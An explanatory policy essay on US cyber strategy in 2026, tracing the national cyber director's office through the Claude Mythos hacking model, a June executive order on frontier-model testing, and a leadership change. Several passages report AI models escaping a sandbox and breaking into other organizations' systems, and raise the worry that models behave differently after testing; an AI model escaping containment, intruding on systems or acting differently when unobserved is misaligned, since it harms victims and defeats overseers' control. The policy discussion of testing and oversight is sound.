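The White House document does not specify what AI developers must do. It does not use the phrase "secure by design", though it includes a promise to build technologies that protect privacy "from design to deployment". In the section on regulation, the White House says the government will "address liability" but does not say whose. In 2023 the White House had proposed making careless software makers pay for their defects. The new wording could mean that or the opposite, shielding companies from lawsuits. The second seems more likely because the sentence is about reducing compliance burdens.

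### Does security help AI spread?

Cairncross made his case most fully about two weeks later, at an event of the McCrary Institute, which studies cyber and infrastructure security. Cybersecurity Dive reported it as a promise that new AI technologies would be secure by design. In the words it quoted, he described an aim, which was for people to see technical security as "a fundamental piece of the ability to scale" AI and move it quickly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

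1. The United States is in a race with China over AI, and winning it means getting AI into wide use quickly.
2. Buyers and allied governments adopt technology they trust.
3. Building security in at the start avoids the long and costly repairs that the internet has needed.
4. Secure American AI will therefore spread faster, and security is no brake on innovation.

He left the second step mostly implicit. He said the administration was urging other countries to buy a "clean U.S. tech stack" because the Chinese alternative "is not secure", and that "the cheap stuff comes with a giant back-end bill".

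There is some evidence for this. Western governments have largely avoided 5G equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, after US intelligence agencies warned that China could use it for spying. But those governments worried mainly about who controlled the vendor, so an American developer could satisfy them even with quite careless security. The US government also needed years of diplomacy to talk other countries out of Chinese products, which suggests that not all buyers put trust ahead of price.

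The internet is an even more awkward example because it spread around the world without much security, though it also supports the claim that adding security later is expensive.

Whether a developer gains by paying for security depends on who bears the losses and what buyers can see. Suppose, with invented figures, that securing a new AI agent costs $10 million and delays its release by three months, during which a faster rival takes $20 million of profit. Without the work, there is a one in ten chance of a breach that costs the developer $100 million and its customers $400 million. The work removes that risk, which saves $50 million on average, but only $10 million of that goes to the developer. Because the developer would give up $30 million in spending and lost profit, it does better by releasing the agent without the work.

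The security work would pay for itself if buyers could check the agent's security and the better product brought in another $25 million of profit. Cairncross relied on this incentive. The work would also pay for itself if the developer had to cover its customers' losses, which is the incentive the 2023 strategy relied on.

His argument is therefore strongest for customers such as large banks and military agencies, which can inspect a product and refuse to buy it. It also works fairly well where the developer would be the main victim, for example if someone stole a valuable model. It is much weaker for a school district choosing between two chatbots that look equally safe, especially if switching later is difficult.

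Buyers need a way to tell secure products from insecure ones, and the attestations that Trump dropped in June 2025 were one attempt to give the government one. If they were only box-ticking, as the White House thought, the government lost little by dropping them. But the administration would then need a better test, and the unpublished framework would have been a natural place for it.

Cairncross also seemed reluctant to blame companies for breaches. On 9 March he said that after an attack by a foreign adversary, the government should not "turn around and blame those who were cyber attacked", as Combs reported in *US to take on states that carry out cyber attacks*. That position is fair to a hospital, but less obviously fair to the customers of a vendor that skipped basic precautions.

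### A short strategy and a missing plan

Critics of the March strategy focused on its lack of detail. In *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America* (2026), Forrester called it the shortest US cyber strategy in a decade and said it lacked substantive guidance on how the government would carry it out. EDUCAUSE told its members, mostly universities, in *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* that they faced no new regulatory obligations. In *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, Fattahi (2026) mainly objected that the government lacked the capacity to meet the strategy's ambitious goals, pointing to deep cuts at CISA.

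The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) contrasted the new strategy with 2023, when the White House wanted to work with companies on more secure products. According to the report, the new strategy suggested that companies would take on hackers directly. Cairncross rejected that reading at the McCrary event. He said that he wanted companies to share what they saw on their networks and that the government would conduct any offensive operations.

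Administration officials replied that they had kept the strategy high-level on purpose and that more detailed guidance would follow, according to Digital Watch's *The US releases national cyber strategy, prioritising offense and AI*. One official told an audience that it gave agencies "clear marching orders", MeriTalk reported. A strategy can reasonably set a direction and leave the details to a plan, but "clear marching orders" is hard to reconcile with a text that assigns no task to any named agency and sets no deadlines. The strategy also placed few duties on companies, partly by design, because the administration wanted less regulation. Cairncross had said an action plan would accompany the strategy, but none was released with it, and ONCD's news page still listed none almost nine months later.

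## After Claude Mythos: regulation, AI in defense and a change of director (April to December 2026)

In April 2026, a month after Trump's cyber strategy came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to a small group of researchers and companies. The administration, which had spent more than a year removing rules on AI, now had to decide whether to examine such models before release and which part of the government should do it.

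### What Mythos could do

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Mythos could also chain vulnerabilities together. For example, one browser flaw might let an attacker run code inside a web page, a second might let that code escape into the operating system, and a third might give it an administrator's powers. A company that delayed fixing all three because each looked minor would have underestimated its risk.

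Defenders could use the same skills to find and fix flaws first, but they had limited time. According to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026), Anthropic expected similar technology to become widely available within six to 18 months, which meant between October 2026 and October 2027. OpenAI soon offered its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a similarly small group.

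Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. A White House briefing also alarmed Vice President JD Vance, according to a news report that SarkariForms reposted. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described another plan, for the Pentagon to test models for federal, state and local governments. In March, by contrast, the White House had asked almost nothing of AI developers.

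### Who led the response?

The White House put Sean Cairncross in charge. Politico (2026) reported that his office met technology companies and trade groups at the end of April, and that he joined Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, in a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. ONCD also proposed a large center under the director of national intelligence to evaluate new models, according to a Washington Post report relayed by MEXC. Officials at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, opposed the proposal.

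Some House members wanted ONCD to do more. In a letter of 13 May published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), they asked Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together to plan for a surge in vulnerability reports. A volunteer who maintains free software might cope with three reports a month, but not with 300, especially if many are wrong.

In mid-May, Politico reported that four current officials and five industry representatives feared Cairncross lacked the urgency and expertise for the job. One official called him and his office "a little bit over their head". Others complained that he would open a meeting and then leave it to his chief of staff, and that one question his office sent to companies was simply "What is the most effective role for the government?" Three officials said that agencies had objected so strongly to his office's first draft of an executive order on AI security that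 it was effectively scrapped.

White House spokesperson Liz Huston replied that Cairncross was "doing excellent work" and working closely with senior officials and companies. One former official said that top-priority cyber issues went through ONCD because Wiles trusted Cairncross. Politico's sources also put ONCD's staff at roughly three dozen, well below the 85 positions in Trump's budget, which Frazier cites, and the nearly 100 under Biden. CISA could not make up the difference because it had lost many people too. In *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026), Michael Daniel, Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy.

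The anonymous officials were not neutral in this turf fight, and some may simply have wanted the job for their own departments. But the complaints continued. On 22 May, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow and that the two disagreed over who should do what. By June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Huston said the two men were working closely together.

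Trump had called off the signing of the order on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. Frazier writes that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly warned the president by phone that the order could slow American companies in the race with China. Neither Cairncross nor Bessent knew in advance. Frazier doubted that ONCD was leading the response, and proposed that Congress give the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, as it had given the US trade representative for trade. That might have settled the dispute with the Treasury, but it would not have prevented the president from changing his mind about the order.

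### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets deadlines for agencies and gives AI developers options.

The order's main term, "covered frontier model", means one of the most capable models whose hacking skills pass a classified threshold. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. During the summer, it could ask the government whether the model is covered. If so, it could give officials access from 1 September, because the order allows up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive the model. The developer and the government could also choose those partners together. The order sets no penalty for a developer that skips all of these steps. Trump added that nothing in this section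 of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

The earlier draft allowed 90 days of early access, according to CSIS. CSIS also doubted that the order would change much, because most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

Agencies had less choice. CISA got 30 days to issue directives for civilian federal networks and to help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools for defense. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with companies that volunteer. If five companies scan the same program, its maintainers may receive five reports of one flaw and many false alarms. The clearinghouse divides up the scanning, checks the results and decides which fixes are most urgent. ONCD's role was mostly to give advice.

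| Task | Who leads | National cyber director's part |
|---|---|---|
| Directives for civilian federal networks | Homeland Security, through CISA | Consulted |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Consulted |
| Finding grant money for AI that detects flaws | White House budget office | Coordinates with the budget office |
| Classified tests and voluntary early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Represents the White House chief of staff |
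| Deciding which models are covered | NSA director | Consulted |

The Brennan Center objected that the Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response. CSIS had a similar worry, and thought the chief of staff's role put politics ahead of technical knowledge. But the order had the chief of staff act through the national cyber director, so Cairncross also had a say, though how much influence this gave him depended on who was chief of staff.

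The voluntary approach lasted less than two weeks in practice. In mid-June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took the models down. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime, which Trump had just declined to authorize in his order. *Trump's national cyber director is stepping down* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that Cairncross held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer. No public account of what they agreed has turned up.

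Senators from both parties wrote to Cairncross about the confusion. Budd (2026), a Republican, asked him and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI keep publishing its tests of AI models, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told it to stop. In August, a letter published by Sen. Warner's office (2026) called for a clear public framework for frontier models. It was addressed to six officials, including Cairncross, which suggests that the senders also did not know who was in charge.

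### Obsolete in 48 hours?

In July, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 4 August, Cairncross said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and would be obsolete 48 hours after the government finished writing it. He wanted "a flexible, adaptable structure" through which companies and government could share information and respond to a breach together, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

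CIO Dive (2026) described the warning as being about "overly prescriptive" rules, which is easier to defend. If Congress had required developers in January to block a list of 500 known hacking prompts, hackers would soon have written others. A law could instead require an outside team to spend two weeks trying to make each new frontier model break out of its sandbox. The team would change its methods as models improved, so the law could stay the same.

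Trump's own order works this way. It directs agencies to "develop and maintain" their classified tests, and the NSA director can move the threshold as models improve. But the order makes participation voluntary for developers, and a two-day shelf life does not explain that choice.

Others wanted such duties to be compulsory. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and dozens of other organizations called for mandatory, independent audits. They complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. That is a problem for information sharing, which works only if a company notices an incident and chooses to report it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, said after the Hugging Face attack that experts from the national laboratories and elsewhere should lead the testing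 of frontier models.

In an October letter, Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to adopt federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can evade a sandbox. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that they also wanted more use of AI in defense. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they addressed the letter to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but not to Cairncross.

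Independent testing requires somebody to decide who counts as independent and how much testing is enough, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. Cairncross's 48-hour claim doesn't show that every testing law would fail. He could fairly argue that a bad one would delay useful models and give false comfort, but that is an argument about how to write the law.

### Old flaws and borrowed time

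On 10 September, Cairncross told the Billington CyberSecurity Summit that AI had "dragged to the surface" problems that had persisted for decades because organizations neglected basic security, rather than created new ones. He said the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (Starks, 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

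He was speaking mainly about finding flaws and writing code, and he was mostly right about those, since the flaws Mythos finds in existing software were already there. But an old flaw becomes more dangerous when attackers can use it sooner. A water utility that takes 30 days to install a fix is protected in time if attackers need 45 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the utility is exposed for four weeks.

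Some of the problems were also new. That same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had broken into another organization's systems. Better passwords and faster fixes would help the victims of such a model, but would not reveal why it attacked or prevent its developer from building another like it.

Buying time also means keeping the most capable models away from adversaries, which Cairncross named as a goal. US security agencies had just accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training their own models on the outputs. But at Black Hat he had said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, and anyone can download an open model, including adversaries. The two aims are compatible if developers openly release only models well behind the frontier, but he does not seem to have said how far behind those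 models should be.

### AI inside critical infrastructure

On 29 September, Cairncross told an event held by USTelecom, a trade group, that the government was working with operators of critical infrastructure to get AI models into use "as quickly as possible" to secure their systems. He said "the Mythos moment" had "crystallized" the administration's work. He also wanted incentives to replace old, unsupported equipment, according to Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*. ONCD had meanwhile created pilot programs, including one to help protect water systems.

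He also said chief executives should know which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) run on their networks and in their supply chains, what those agents can access, and who authorized them. This is sensible advice because a contractor's billing agent at a water utility, for example, might use an account that also has access to the pumps, and nobody may notice until the agent does something odd.

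It also puts work on the buyer, although Chris Inglis had wanted to move the burden from users to the makers of technology, and in March Cairncross had promised AI that was secure by design. A utility can limit what an agent can access, but it can do little to check how the underlying model will behave. The model's developer is much better placed to test that.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI, to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Congress had created ONCD to do a very similar job for cybersecurity. Trump chose Clayton, the intelligence chief, to chair the force. This gave Clayton the kind of role in AI that ONCD had reportedly proposed for his office in May, but without ONCD in the lead.

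CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The omission is odd because CISA works with infrastructure operators every day, and the June order had given it several of the tasks that the new group would need to coordinate. CISA kept those tasks, however, and its chief, Nick Andersen, had praised the clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, at Black Hat.

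Clayton's influence also grew elsewhere. By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the independence of the center's tests.

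### Cairncross leaves

Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November, after a week in which technical failures grounded flights and disrupted banks, email and an NSA network. Officials denied that cyberattacks caused the failures. Reporters heard at least three explanations for his exit.

Two sources told Isenstadt and Curi that Cairncross's departure was amicable. They said he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Later that day, White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller, by then Trump's chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out. One said Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials" for the job. An official told The Hill that the White House had let him go. Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026) collects these accounts. Geller (2026) reported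 in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross had lost favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security.

The explanations are mostly compatible, since an official can lose a dispute, get pushed out and still leave on polite terms. Credentials alone are the least convincing explanation, because Cairncross had told senators in 2025 that he had no technical background, and Trump had appointed him anyway. His standing, however, had changed. Cameron and Volz (2026) wrote in *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down* that he appeared increasingly sidelined on AI after Clayton's appointment, and that colleagues saw him as close to Wiles, who had since left.

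The White House first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. Four days later it changed the plan so that Trump would nominate her for the permanent post and Clayton would fill in until the Senate confirmed her. An official attributed the change to "overwhelming" support for Davies from industry and government. Matishak (2026), in *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*, does not mention a legal reason, but there probably was one, because federal law generally bars an outsider from serving as acting head of an office while nominated to lead it.

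Davies had run security at Unilever and Estée Lauder, so nobody was likely to repeat the complaint about credentials. Clayton said he would work with ONCD's staff to give her a "seamless transition". In the meantime he was running the intelligence community, the Super Intelligence Force and ONCD. This gave the office the closeness to the president that its early critics thought it would need, but only part of Clayton's time. CISA might also have to wait for a new leader, because two senators said they would slow Michael LoSapio's nomination after he refused to say who had won the 2020 election (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

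### The encryption warnings

ONCD issued its first major public warning under Clayton on 2 December, in a joint statement with the NSA and CISA. The three agencies wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

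The NSA separately went further the same day, telling operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. One reason is that spies can copy encrypted data now and store it until they can decrypt it. Hospital records copied today could still do harm if someone decrypts them in 2040, whereas a one-time login code would be worthless by then.

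Days earlier, Anthropic had published research in which one of its models found a theoretical attack on some lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind several post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin noted that it was unclear whether the agencies meant this research, though the NSA had referred to more than one company. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's systems, and the NSA did not change its advice on the lattice-based standards.

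In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move to the new algorithms quickly. A hurried replacement can also cause damage, such as locking a hospital out of its records. Trump had already set deadlines in June for federal systems to switch, 2030 or 2031 for the most important and 2035 for the rest.

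Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blamed much of the panic on the government's refusal to say which encryption was affected. The agencies may have had good reason, since naming a weakness before a fix exists would help attackers, but their silence left a hospital unable to tell which of its systems to replace first. The most useful advice for such a hospital was probably to build systems that can switch algorithms easily, which Otto (2026) emphasized in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. A hospital can start on that without knowing which algorithm is weak.
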